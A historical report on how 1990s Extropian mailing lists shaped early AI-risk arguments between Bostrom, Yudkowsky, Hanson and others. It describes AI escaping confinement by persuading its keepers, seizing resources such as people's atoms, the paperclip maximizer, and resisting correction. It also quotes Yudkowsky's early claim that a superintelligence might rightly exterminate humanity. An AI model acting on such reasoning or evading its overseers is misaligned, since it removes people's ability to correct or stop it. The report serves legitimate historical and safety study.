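# How transhumanists and early AI safety researchers overlapped, split and influenced each other

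## Who the Extropians and transhumanists were

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits such as ageing, death and present intelligence. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, and this report covers the strand concerned with losing control of very capable systems. During the 1990s a small circle of transhumanists who called themselves Extropians, many of them young American men, used an email list and a handful of conferences to discuss machines more intelligent than people. Two participants, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later founded institutes that helped make the dangers of such machines a subject of research.

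The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, before the movement began, for humanity's attempt to transcend itself with "man remaining man", as Bostrom recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). The modern sense comes from Max More, a British philosopher who studied at Oxford, moved to California for his doctorate and changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats his 1990 definition, which covers any philosophy of life that aims to use science and technology to speed up the evolution of intelligence and carry it past the human stage. Humanists had relied on education and culture to improve people, but More proposed to change the body and brain as well, until people became "posthuman", free of disease and ageing and with far greater powers of thought.

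More's version of transhumanism took its name from "extropy", a word that his friend Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, coined in January 1988 while researching the link between entropy and information. Bell (1997) explained on the mailing list that he wanted a word for movement towards greater information, and that "negentropy" already had a narrow technical meaning. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and Extropians as those who seek to increase it. Nobody can measure extropy, and the Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* treats it as a metaphor for a set of attitudes. The FAQ adds that entropy is sometimes useful, since the burning of the sun's fuel allowed life to evolve.

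### What they hoped for

Many of the Extropians' hopes concerned death. According to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several Extropians and wrote a critical portrait of them, *The Extropian Creed* (2000), More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation. Cryonics is the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let the bodies thaw, and ice crystals did massive damage to cells. Extropians defended cryonics with a table by Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher. In the table, a person who signs up lives if cryonics works and is dead if it fails, while a person who does not sign up is dead either way, so signing up costs only money. The table gives no odds, however, and Dave Krieger, who presented it in the FAQ, granted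 that repair was "far from a certainty".

Repairing frozen cells would take machines of molecular size, which is one reason Extropians admired the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler argued that such machines could assemble almost anything from individual atoms. That same year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology and work towards its safe use. Most scientists who now use the word "nanotechnology" mean something more modest, and the chemist Richard Smalley denied that Drexler's assemblers were possible. Bostrom thought the published criticisms were weak. He said the likely results of Drexler's technology included an end to most disease, the revival of cryonics patients and the rapid production of vast arsenals.

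Uploading means copying a mind from a brain into a computer. Bostrom describes three steps. A scanner records the brain in enough detail, perhaps by imaging thin slices under powerful microscopes. Software reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A supercomputer then runs the model, and the original mind, with its memories and personality, continues as software in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed over whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived. According to More, most of them are functionalists, who think that a mental state is defined by its causal role. On that view, materials other than neurons could play the same role.

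Machine intelligence was one item on the list, but it differed from the others because a clever enough machine might deliver them. According to Goertzel, the young Yudkowsky thought the best course was to build a computer smarter than people and let it solve the remaining puzzles. He proposed doing this with a "seed AI", a program designed to improve its own design repeatedly. The argument dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines, which could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

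The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the name for this prospect. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described the Singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which present humans could no longer predict what came next. He saw four routes to it:

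- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that do the same, together with their users;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Smarter minds would speed up progress, including progress in making still smarter minds, so the change might come very quickly. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

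Vinge also warned in his paper that the physical extinction of humanity was a possible outcome, and he doubted the safeguards proposed at the time. Drexler had suggested holding superhuman machines behind physical barriers or binding them with rules. Vinge replied that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He did not expect a ban to work either, because the advantages of automation were so great that a law would only ensure someone else got there first. He put some hope in raising human intelligence.

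Many Extropians used the word "Singularity" more loosely, for any sudden transformation by technology. In *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), the sociologist James Hughes reported a poll of the mailing list from early 2002 in which the average respondent expected the next radical upheaval in 2017. Twenty-one per cent expected no single event, and most of the others expected one to come from computing or AI, medicine or nanotechnology.

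### A magazine, a mailing list and five conferences

More and Bell published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988, printing 50 copies. According to Goertzel, it had several thousand subscribers by 1997, when it moved to the Web. More and Bell also founded a non-profit, the Extropy Institute, in 1990 according to its closing letter or 1992 according to Bostrom and Hughes. The email list began in 1991. Bostrom thought it was perhaps the most important thing the institute ran, and he recalled that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s.

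Some of its regulars had little interest in joining a movement. Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, wrote about how mind uploading would affect an economy and proposed markets for betting on ideas. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden, where he founded the transhumanist group Aleph. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer who married More, wrote manifestos on transhumanist art and later became the institute's president. Newspapers found the circle easy to mock. *The Tomorrow People*, an Observer cover story by McClellan (1995), called it a "Californian cult" in its strapline.

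The programmes of the five Extro conferences, collected in the Extropy Institute's *Extro Conferences*, give a rough measure of how much AI mattered to the group. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the 1994 keynote, on a coming age of robots that he expected to supersede humans. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, followed in 1995. In 1997 Drexler gave a talk called "How to be Cautious and Conservative", and Minsky and Hanson sat on a panel about whether AI would arrive gradually or as a Singularity. The 1999 meeting was mostly about ageing and genetic engineering. Only in 2001 was there a panel on making superintelligence safe, called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". (Superintelligence means an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field.) Yudkowsky and Sandberg were on the panel, and one of the sponsors was the Singularity Institute for Artificial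 Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had helped found the year before. Across all five programmes, AI shared the time with life extension, law, privacy and markets, and very little of the time went to its dangers.

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. In its *Next Steps* (2006), Vita-More announced that the board considered the institute's mission "essentially completed". She wanted members to focus on promoting More's Proactionary Principle, the rule that the harm done by holding a technology back deserves as much weight as the technology's risks. A former board member, writing for the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist non-profit, said the institute had also had "little financial support". More ran Alcor from 2011 to 2020.

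### Where danger appears in the Extropian Principles

More revised his statement of Extropian values several times. Version 3.0, from 1998, has seven principles:

- Perpetual progress: seeking more intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and expansion into space.
- Self-transformation: improving one's own mind, body and character, by critical thinking and experiment as well as by technology.
- Practical optimism: acting on positive expectations instead of waiting for God or the state.
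- Intelligent technology: applying science to overcome inherited biological limits.
- Open society: free speech, the rule of law, decentralised power and voluntary exchange.
- Self-direction: independent thought and personal responsibility.
- Rational thinking: openness to criticism, including criticism of Extropian beliefs.

More addressed danger from technology in half a sentence, under the fourth principle. He wrote that Extropians "favor careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but would neither stifle advancement nor cringe before the unfamiliar. A little later he listed artificial intelligence as one of fifteen developments that would speed a transformation for the better. He did not mention extinction. When he used the word "dangerous", he meant people, chiefly those who suppress ideas or gather coercive power. He discussed risk as something an individual takes on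 by choice and should be free to judge without interference. That view suits a person who tries a new drug on himself, but it offers little help with a machine that might harm people who never agreed to the risk.

The 1995 version had a sharper tone, and in it More accused "apocalyptic" environmentalists of "irresponsible doomsday predictions". In its introduction to the 2001 conference, the institute was more willing to concede that artificial intelligence, bioengineering and nanotechnology had dangers as well as great promise. It also called for a "cultural counter-offensive" against those who wanted to restrain these technologies.

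### Libertarians and democrats

Early Extropians were libertarian, and some wanted no state at all. In 1991 *Extropy* published Bell on "privately produced law", and until version 3.0 the Principles included "spontaneous order", which praised the free market as a better coordinator than any government. In version 3.0 More replaced it with "open society", a principle that many kinds of liberal state could satisfy. Hughes dates this change to 2000 and attributes it partly to the growth of less libertarian groups in Europe in 1999 and 2000. But version 3.0 carries a 1998 copyright, so the growth of those groups can hardly have caused the change. In the 2002 poll, 56 per cent of members still chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance".

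The main alternative to Extropianism was the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded in early 1998 for transhumanists of every political view. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, announced it on the Extropians' own mailing list on 2 February. Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement*, gave its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline" and promised to make the public aware of both the risks and the benefits of the new technologies. Unlike More's Principles, the association's Transhumanist Declaration warns that it would be tragic "if intelligent life went extinct because of some disaster or war" involving technology, as well as if needless prohibitions cost humanity the benefits. It also differs in extending moral concern to all sentient beings, including artificial minds. The two groups still overlapped,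 since More contributed to the association's founding documents and thanked Bostrom for comments on version 3.0 of the Principles.

Hughes, who taught at Trinity College in Connecticut, became the association's secretary after a meeting in 2001 and did much of the work of building it. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and in 2008 it renamed itself Humanity+. Hughes called his position democratic transhumanism, which combined support for enhancement technology with social-democratic economics. He wanted governments to regulate new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone. The Extropy Institute's FAQ objected that people with such views said "democracy" when they meant a socialist goal of forcing everyone to be equal.

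Hughes also charged that Extropians generally dismissed catastrophic risks. He was a rival organiser when he wrote this, and the panels of 1997 and 2001 are evidence against so broad a claim, though it describes the Principles fairly accurately. People's politics also did not predict their interest in AI. Yudkowsky, who thought more than almost anyone on the list about how a superintelligence should behave, was a libertarian at the time.

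No organised field of AI safety existed in the 1990s. Good, Drexler and Vinge had each written about controlling superhuman machines, but no institute or research programme connected their work. On 1 September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians list who had founded the Extropy and Foresight institutes, where their early money came from and how they became non-profits. He added that the question was not a promise. At the time, the list was one of the few places where people could argue about whether humans could control a superintelligence.

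## How the mailing lists produced the first arguments about AI risk

The Extropians list was an email list that sent each message to every subscriber. People usually replied by quoting the earlier message a few lines at a time and answering each passage underneath. If a writer skipped an awkward objection, the whole list could see the omission, and the person who had raised it could quote it again.

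The Extropy Institute set up the list for members to receive news and talk to one another, but outsiders could also take part. When Vinge joined a discussion there in 1998, Hanson passed his messages on to the list. Regulars included Hal Finney, a programmer who was later among the first users of Bitcoin, and Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who worked on early ideas for digital money. More later recalled, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, that the novelist Charles Stross credited years of reading the list for the ideas in his novel *Accelerando*.

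Many of these discussions survive. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which describes a tool for browsing the messages, the main archive holds about 130,000 messages written by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. They cover Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology, morality and politics as well as AI. After the old list had technical problems, its members rebuilt it on a new platform, and the two archives together hold about 256,000 messages. But subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private, and only some of those have since become public, so arguments that look new in 1998 may be older.

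Warnings about intelligent machines were older than the mailing lists. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines might replace people as the dominant beings on Earth, and by 1970 Good had argued that nobody could rely on switching off a superintelligent machine, so its designers would have to attend to its motives. On the list, opponents could now reply within hours. At the end of 1998, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about whether a superintelligence would need any built-in motives.

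### Doubts about Vinge's timing

In 1998 Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea of the Singularity properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explained that conversations about it ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to write comments of up to 1,500 words. Thirteen did, mostly science-fiction writers and people from the Extropian circle. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler, who had written most about intelligent machines, were invited but did not comment. Vinge answered the comments, and in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) invited the whole mailing list to join a debate, which ran from 6 to 20 September.

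Hanson did not dispute that machines might one day surpass people. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept almost any change over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took Vinge to be arguing that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He saw two problems with this:

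- Progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster.
- Computers had become vastly faster over the past century, and the rate of progress had hardly changed.

In his written comment, Hanson added a reason to expect diminishing returns. People tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Average intelligence test scores had risen a great deal during the twentieth century and engineers had gained powerful software, but computer chips kept improving at a steady pace because the design problems had become harder too. A machine that made itself one per cent smarter might take as long or longer to gain the next one per cent.

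Finney replied that computers had not yet had a chance to matter, because their total power was still tiny compared with that of human brains. Once it was thousands or millions of times greater, problem-solving might improve by a similar factor. Hanson granted that this was a plausible way to think about growth. He said it might still mean only an economy that doubled every two years or so, which would be extraordinary but might fall short of what Vinge had described.

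More expected human-level AI to arrive but doubted the next step, to superintelligence. He found it odd that most people doubted the first step instead. A human-level mind running very fast would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and its imagination would still be limited. Many human scientists already worked on intelligence in parallel and had not raised their own. Even a true superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so More forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which the world would change more gradually than the machine did.

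Yudkowsky had published an argument on the other side. It assumed that computers double in speed every two years while humans design them, and that computers as fast as humans then take over the designing. Their first doubling takes two years. Since they now think twice as fast, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite. Hanson objected that the number of people had tripled since 1930 without shortening the doubling time to match, and that twice as many chip designers would probably not halve it. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, not as a realistic scenario. He remained as confident as before, however. He thought that with a project the size of the Manhattan Project, and computing power equal to a human brain, he could produce a transhuman intelligence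 within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

This dispute over speed mattered for safety because people can correct mistakes during a slow change. Vinge still thought a very fast take-off was the most likely outcome, but he hoped for a slow one, which he wrote would be "ever so much safer". In the worst case he could think of, two countries race to build military superintelligences, each convinced that the first to succeed will win permanently, and they take greater risks as the race nears its end. He thought that this "might be a real extinction event".

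Hanson did not think his experiment had worked. He complained on 11 September that people preferred to discuss their own versions of the Singularity, so no single version received enough criticism. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate until someone turned it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. On 16 September Hanson gave up, having concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than big changes after superhumans arrived. Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible in which an economist, a nanotechnologist, a programmer and several others each see the Singularity in terms of their own trade and are still debating it at the end.

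### Two views of what a superintelligence would want

In the written comments, Bostrom also disagreed with Vinge on a point that the September debate mostly passed over. Vinge had said that nobody could know what lay beyond the Singularity. Bostrom answered that people might be able to predict a good deal if they knew what the first superintelligence valued, because a mind with that much power would reshape the world to suit its values. He thought it would have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. He called it an error to expect a clever enough machine to rebel and choose some worthier goal, since it need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one.

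Yudkowsky took the opposite view in his own comment. He thought beings produced by the Singularity would be better than humans at working out what was good, more likely to be moved by it and better able to bring it about. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. He also had a technical reason for leaving human goals out of an AI. An instruction such as "serve humans" depends on what the machine takes "humans" and "serve" to mean, and a machine that began to reason badly would go on pursuing the distorted instruction. He thought that if the machine's goals rested on reasoning alone, they would collapse when the reasoning failed, and the machine would stop.

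List members argued over the two positions that December. In *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, posted on 2 December, Paul Hughes (1998) objected to Yudkowsky's order of loyalties. (He is not the sociologist James Hughes.) Hughes wrote that he would choose his own survival over any chain of logic, and asked why humanity could not take a slower path. At least six people wrote in the thread that followed, which was still running on 11 December.

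Yudkowsky (1998), who was nineteen, answered the same day. He argued that as technology advances, creating a superintelligence or destroying the world takes fewer resources, until one person with nanotechnology could do either. Any agreement to go slowly would therefore fail, because both good and bad people would have strong reasons to cheat. A small group could not solve the problem by seizing the technology, because it would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. Waiting would not remove any of the dangers, and humanity could already blow itself up. Hughes had said he would accept a rapid Singularity if there were no slow and friendly alternative, and Yudkowsky told him there was none.

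That was his argument for people who cared about human survival. His own reason was different, and it ran roughly as follows:

1. Either moral questions have true answers, independent of anyone's opinion, or they do not. If they do not, no choice is better than another, so a person loses nothing by acting as if they do.
2. No human knows what the answers are.
3. A superintelligence could work them out.
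4. Having worked them out, it would act on them.
5. The right thing to do now is therefore to create a superintelligence.

In a passage that Hughes quoted back to him, Yudkowsky said he was willing to accept that humanity's extermination "may be the ethically correct thing to do". But he added that he was not proposing to carry it out and that a superintelligence should make the decision.

Bostrom entered the thread on 4 December by attacking step 2. He wrote that people may not know every moral truth, but nearly everyone on the list knew that it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. Another simple moral truth they knew, he argued, might be that those now alive should have the chance to survive the Singularity. If postponing the Singularity by one year would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it, Bostrom felt "pretty sure" that the right thing would be to wait.

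Yudkowsky replied about three hours later. He granted that his argument would fail if step 2 were false, but he did not think that Bostrom had shown this. He put the probability that torture for fun is not right at 90 per cent or more, but he did not claim to know that it is wrong. He argued that if saving the people now alive was the moral thing to do, the superintelligence would see that and save them. If the superintelligence turned out not to be bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying. He thought it made no moral difference whether the Singularity came now or in several hundred years, but he was in a hurry because humanity might destroy itself first.

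Other members questioned different parts of the argument. Finney wanted a definition of a moral system and offered the example of a simulated creature with an algorithm for choosing its actions. Yudkowsky said this was almost exactly how he saw it. Alejandro Dubrovsky asked how anyone could know that discovering the meaning of life would be a good thing. Yudkowsky answered that, good or bad, it was better for a superintelligence to find out and act accordingly, which only works as an answer for someone who already accepts step 4.

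### Intelligence and moral motivation

Bostrom next attacked step 4, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted at length in his post of 6 December 1998. Bostrom wrote, "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral." He pointed to very intelligent people who were also very wicked, and saw no reason why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was ready to believe that a sufficiently intelligent being could recognise good and bad, but whether it would be motivated to act on that knowledge was a separate question that depended on how much it cared. He concluded that the builders should give a superintelligence strong moral drives and tie them to a morality that placed great value on human survival.

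Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motive to do it, and Yudkowsky needed something like that to be true of machines. Others think a person can see what is right and not care. Bostrom only had to show that nobody could rely on the first view, not prove the second, because the consequences of a mistake were so severe and Yudkowsky's proposed test could only be run once.

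Bostrom later named this idea the orthogonality thesis, which states that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a defence of the thesis published years afterwards, starts from the same kind of evidence, that scientists and mathematicians are often very intelligent and their ethics have been "all over the map". It then argues that if people can build human-level AIs, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for superintelligences. Bostrom made a narrower claim in his post of December 1998, where he granted that a superintelligence would probably know what was good. His park-bench example from that summer is closer to the full thesis. The evidence from wicked geniuses is not very strong, because all humans have similar brains and a narrow range of intelligence, but it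 does show that a very intelligent mind can have bad goals.

### The trouble with building values in

Yudkowsky thought that giving an AI a particular set of values was "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human" and wrote that if the definition were too rigid, an AI that valued human survival might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to upload themselves or even relieve their own boredom. He said he would prefer a quick death. His broader worry was about what he called the trajectory. He argued that an AI that improves itself will carry its builders' mistakes along with it, and that these will either cancel out, in which case the AI reaches the correct morality and nobody needed to build the values in, or grow, in which case nobody can say where it will end up.

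He gave a one per cent chance that forcing values on an AI would bring people to a "paradise" they would not otherwise reach. He thought the plan would also require either banning improvements to human intelligence or forcing the same values on people, and that forcing them on people would reduce the chance by another factor of a hundred, to one in ten thousand. He gave no basis for either figure, and they are best read as a measure of how strongly he felt.

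Yudkowsky was arguing against trying to control a superintelligence, but his example is an early and clear statement of a problem now studied by people who want to control one. They call it value specification, the difficulty of stating what people want so that a very capable system following the statement to the letter does not produce something horrible. Bostrom later called such a failure "perverse instantiation". The problem was not new in 1998, since the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi had argued in 1974 that a robot ordered never to harm people would need almost unlimited knowledge of what is good and bad for them in every possible situation.

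Bostrom argued in a reply of 7 December 1998 that the builders of a superintelligence would not have to write out a complete morality. People already have some moral system, he wrote, even if it exists only in the way they use words such as "good". A superintelligence could work out that system and how people meant it to apply to particular cases. The builders would need to point to a morality that valued human survival and a gradual change into posthumans, and to give the superintelligence "a strong desire to live by this moral system". Asked what would happen if they got it wrong, he conceded that humanity might be finished.

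The first half of this proposal, which has the machine work out what its makers mean, resembles what Bostrom called "indirect normativity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It deals quite well with the rigid definition of "human", because a machine that understood its makers' intentions would know that they had not meant eternal boredom. The second half is harder, because understanding what people intended does not make a machine want it, as Bostrom had just argued. He did not explain how anyone would give a machine that desire.

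Bostrom also suggested, as a safeguard, that the moral system could include a clause letting people or their descendants vote to set aside any of its other rules. Researchers now call the wider idea corrigibility, meaning that an AI does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. Bostrom's clause differed in that it was itself one of the machine's values, so it would protect people only if the builders had installed those values successfully. A superintelligence that respected votes might also be very good at persuading voters. Bostrom offered the clause as an example and told Yudkowsky that he could surely think of better safeguards if he tried.

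### Whether to wait

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply over delay in the same two posts. Bostrom accepted that "sooner is better" might be a good rule of thumb, but thought there were clear cases for taking more precautions before launch, and that with the Singularity people should take "as many precausions as we have time for". Yudkowsky replied that delay always did harm, though circumstances could affect how much. To support this, he replaced "Singularity" with "intelligence enhancement" and asked whether it could ever be better to be stupid than smart when the fate of the world was at stake.

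Yudkowsky's substitution assumes what Bostrom denied. A person who becomes smarter keeps their own aims and pursues them better, so it is hard to see how they could lose. If the new intelligence belongs to a machine with other aims, people have no guarantee of benefiting, and a year spent working on its motives could be very valuable. Yudkowsky's other argument, that humanity might destroy itself while it waited, does not depend on the substitution and was much harder to answer, because it required comparing two risks that nobody could measure.

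Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop, though they could get run over trying to slow it down. Bostrom answered that they should latch on to the truck before it picked up speed and "try to get into the driver's seat". Yudkowsky had also said that making sure the machines were kind to humans would be immoral. Bostrom thought that people should do it even if it were slightly immoral, because they wanted to live and the universe had enough resources to spare some for those who refused to upload. He also saw kindness to humans as moral insurance, since a superintelligence might destroy humanity before it became clear that human life had great value.

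Yudkowsky wrote on 6 December that he and Bostrom were "basically in agreement" about moral knowledge, but they still disagreed about motivation, built-in values and delay. By 11 December Bostrom was explaining to Dubrovsky that he did not claim that ethics had objective truths, only that if it did, the wrongness of torture for fun was a good candidate. When Yudkowsky pressed him to start discussing immediately how to control a superintelligence, Bostrom said he hoped to write a paper on it over the Christmas holiday. He published on the subject in 2002 and 2003, and within a few years Yudkowsky had come round to the view that people must design a superintelligence's goals.

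### Why a machine might want people's atoms

The argument resumed in March 1999 in a thread about Yudkowsky's plans for AI. Billy Brown, another member, wrote that he had heard many frightening stories about the Singularity and that none came close to making sense. He argued that a seed AI able to become enormously powerful in a short time would move past nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed. He could not imagine it caring about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms".

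Bostrom answered that if the AI would be better off with human atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make sure that it was ethical. Yudkowsky had used the same image the previous summer, when he wrote that he did not know whether Singularities improve the races that create them or "disassemble us for spare atoms". Bostrom gave a reason to expect the second outcome. An AI with no reason to spare people would take their atoms for even a small gain, without hating people or needing the atoms.

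Writers on AI now call this resource acquisition and class it as an instrumental goal, one useful for reaching almost any other goal. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to build park benches can both use more matter and energy. The argument has a gap, because an AI might also have reasons to leave people alone. They might be hard to fight or useful to trade with, or the AI might prefer to live somewhere else. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who commented on Vinge's paper, had suggested in 1998 that superintelligent machines might not compete with humans for the same resources, much as people and bacteria both thrive on Earth. Bostrom's reasoning is strongest when the AI is so powerful that taking the atoms takes almost no effort, the case Brown had described.

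Two days earlier in the same thread, Yudkowsky had still been relying on intelligence to settle the matter. He wrote that he would do nothing irrevocable until he was so intelligent that he would reach the same truth whatever ideas he had started with. He recognised that very advanced minds might instead remain "sensitive to the initial conditions". If they do, the first programmers' choices matter permanently.

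### SL4

In early 2000 Yudkowsky set up his own mailing list, SL4. Its first message dates from 6 February, and by March members were using an address at OneList, a mailing list host. SL4 stands for Shock Level Four, the top of a scale he had devised to rank people by how advanced a future they could face without alarm. People at level 0 are comfortable with the technology of the day. Level 1 covers technology that is just arriving, level 2 much longer lives and travel to other planets, level 3 nanotechnology, uploading and human-level AI, and level 4 the Singularity and the end of life as people know it.

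The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* advised readers to find the level they could contemplate with "calm acceptance". They had probably chosen correctly if the lower levels seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. Most Extropians belonged at level 3. Foresight also recommended using the scale to persuade people, since careful wording could move them up it. In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone was using shock levels to describe what fascinated them, though he had meant the levels to measure "what *didn't* shock you anymore". He joked that by his own measure New Age believers scored about minus three, because pyramids could still impress them.

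After the discussions of 1998, a separate list had an obvious appeal. On the Extropians list, anyone who wanted to discuss how to build a safe superintelligence first had to argue about whether one was possible and how quickly it would change the world, among threads on cryonics and politics. SL4 was for people who took the prospect for granted and wanted to discuss what to do about it, though it was less strict in practice. In one early message, the head of a small technology company recommended a telephone assistant that he thought was as competent as a high-school intern.

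The arrangement also had a drawback, because a list that assumed the Singularity would be less likely to hear from people like Hanson and More. They had made the best objections to a sudden Singularity, and neither held the level 4 outlook. Members of either list could still read the other, though, and many people used both. SL4 eventually gathered more than 21,000 messages, and in September 2003 Bostrom was the guest in its online chat room.

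### The uncertain origin of the paperclips

The best-known illustration of these arguments is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and turns the Earth, people included, into paperclips and paperclip factories. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Sandberg and Yudkowsky, both regulars of the Extropians list, said in an online debate with More and Vita-More in January 2026 that they may have come up with it. Yudkowsky had been surer in 2018, when he told an interviewer that as far as he knew the idea was his.

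The earliest known public mention of the paperclip-making AI is a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He wrote that the hostile AIs he had in mind would have no redeeming qualities, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea, so he may have used them before. Yudkowsky believes he did, in an earlier message about losing control of an AI's goals, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Searches of the Extropians and SL4 archives have found no older mention by him or Sandberg.

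Bostrom used the paperclip example in a paper he presented at a conference in Germany in the summer of 2003, and his version became famous. He put the paper on his website in early August, about five months after Yudkowsky's message, but people usually submit conference papers months in advance, so he may well have written it before March. He cited Yudkowsky in it on other subjects but credited nobody for the paperclips. In 1998 he had also published the park bench example, in which the universe is likewise converted into as many copies as possible of an arbitrary object. Going by the written evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to use paperclips, but Bostrom had already published the first version of the thought experiment. Either could have borrowed from the other in conversation, or both from Sandberg.

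Bostrom and Yudkowsky also came to disagree about the lesson of the paperclip example. In Bostrom's version, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the AI's goals. Researchers now call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that people give the system the wrong goal. According to the LessWrong entry *paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky later said he had intended a failure of inner alignment, in which people give the AI one goal but its internal workings settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to them. In his account, the paperclips were tiny molecular shapes that happened to satisfy the machine's strange goal most efficiently, and nobody had asked it to make them. The message of March 2003 is too short to show which lesson he had in mind when he wrote it.

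## How a plan to hasten superintelligence became a plan to make it safe

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted two documents that he hoped would get people to work on bringing about the Singularity instead of only discussing it. He still believed, as he had told Bostrom in 1998, that a superintelligence would work out what was right and act on it, so the remaining question for him was how to build one quickly.

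*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed developing a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to wars that might kill everyone. He estimated that, at the rate of progress at the time, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 or earlier, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He considered uploading too far behind to catch up. AI was easier to invest in, and he thought a deliberate effort could bring it forward by ten years or more.

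Yudkowsky explained the choice with a rule for comparing actions. For each action, a person lists the possible futures, multiplies the probability of each by its value, and adds up the results. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the Singularity with 50 per cent, while another gives 20 and 45 per cent. The second is better if the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. But the result depends on which futures are included, and the example left out a Singularity that killed everyone. He wrote, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity people got. If he had divided the Singularity into good and fatal versions, haste would have had a downside as well as a benefit.

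The plan called for volunteers to write a core AI program and a new programming language, Flare, and release both as free, open-source software. Companies would adopt the AI because it made software cheaper to write and debug, and their programmers would improve it further. Finally, a funded team would run the finished seed AI, which Yudkowsky called the Last Program, on rented supercomputers. He estimated that the work needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.

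He treated public opinion and government mainly as obstacles. He wrote that the easiest path would have "no interference from politicians" and go unnoticed outside a technology-loving minority, though he doubted this would last. If legislators tried to regulate AI, he thought his side should oppose or evade the rules and, if necessary, move the project to Australia or China.

### The case for speed

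The companion document, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), was a statement of belief for the people who would do the work. A "Singularitarian" had been someone who thought that technological progress would cause a Singularity. Yudkowsky redefined the word to mean someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to create it. He required Singularitarians to want the Singularity for everyone, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind. He traced the movement's ideas to transhumanism and Extropianism, which had given it a strong individualism and a dislike of authority.

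He repeated his 1998 argument that waiting would not remove the danger, and gave other reasons to hurry. About 150,000 people died every day, and he wanted his four grandparents, who were all alive, to stay that way. He also argued that enforcing a delay would drive the research into secrecy, probably among rogue states or terrorists.

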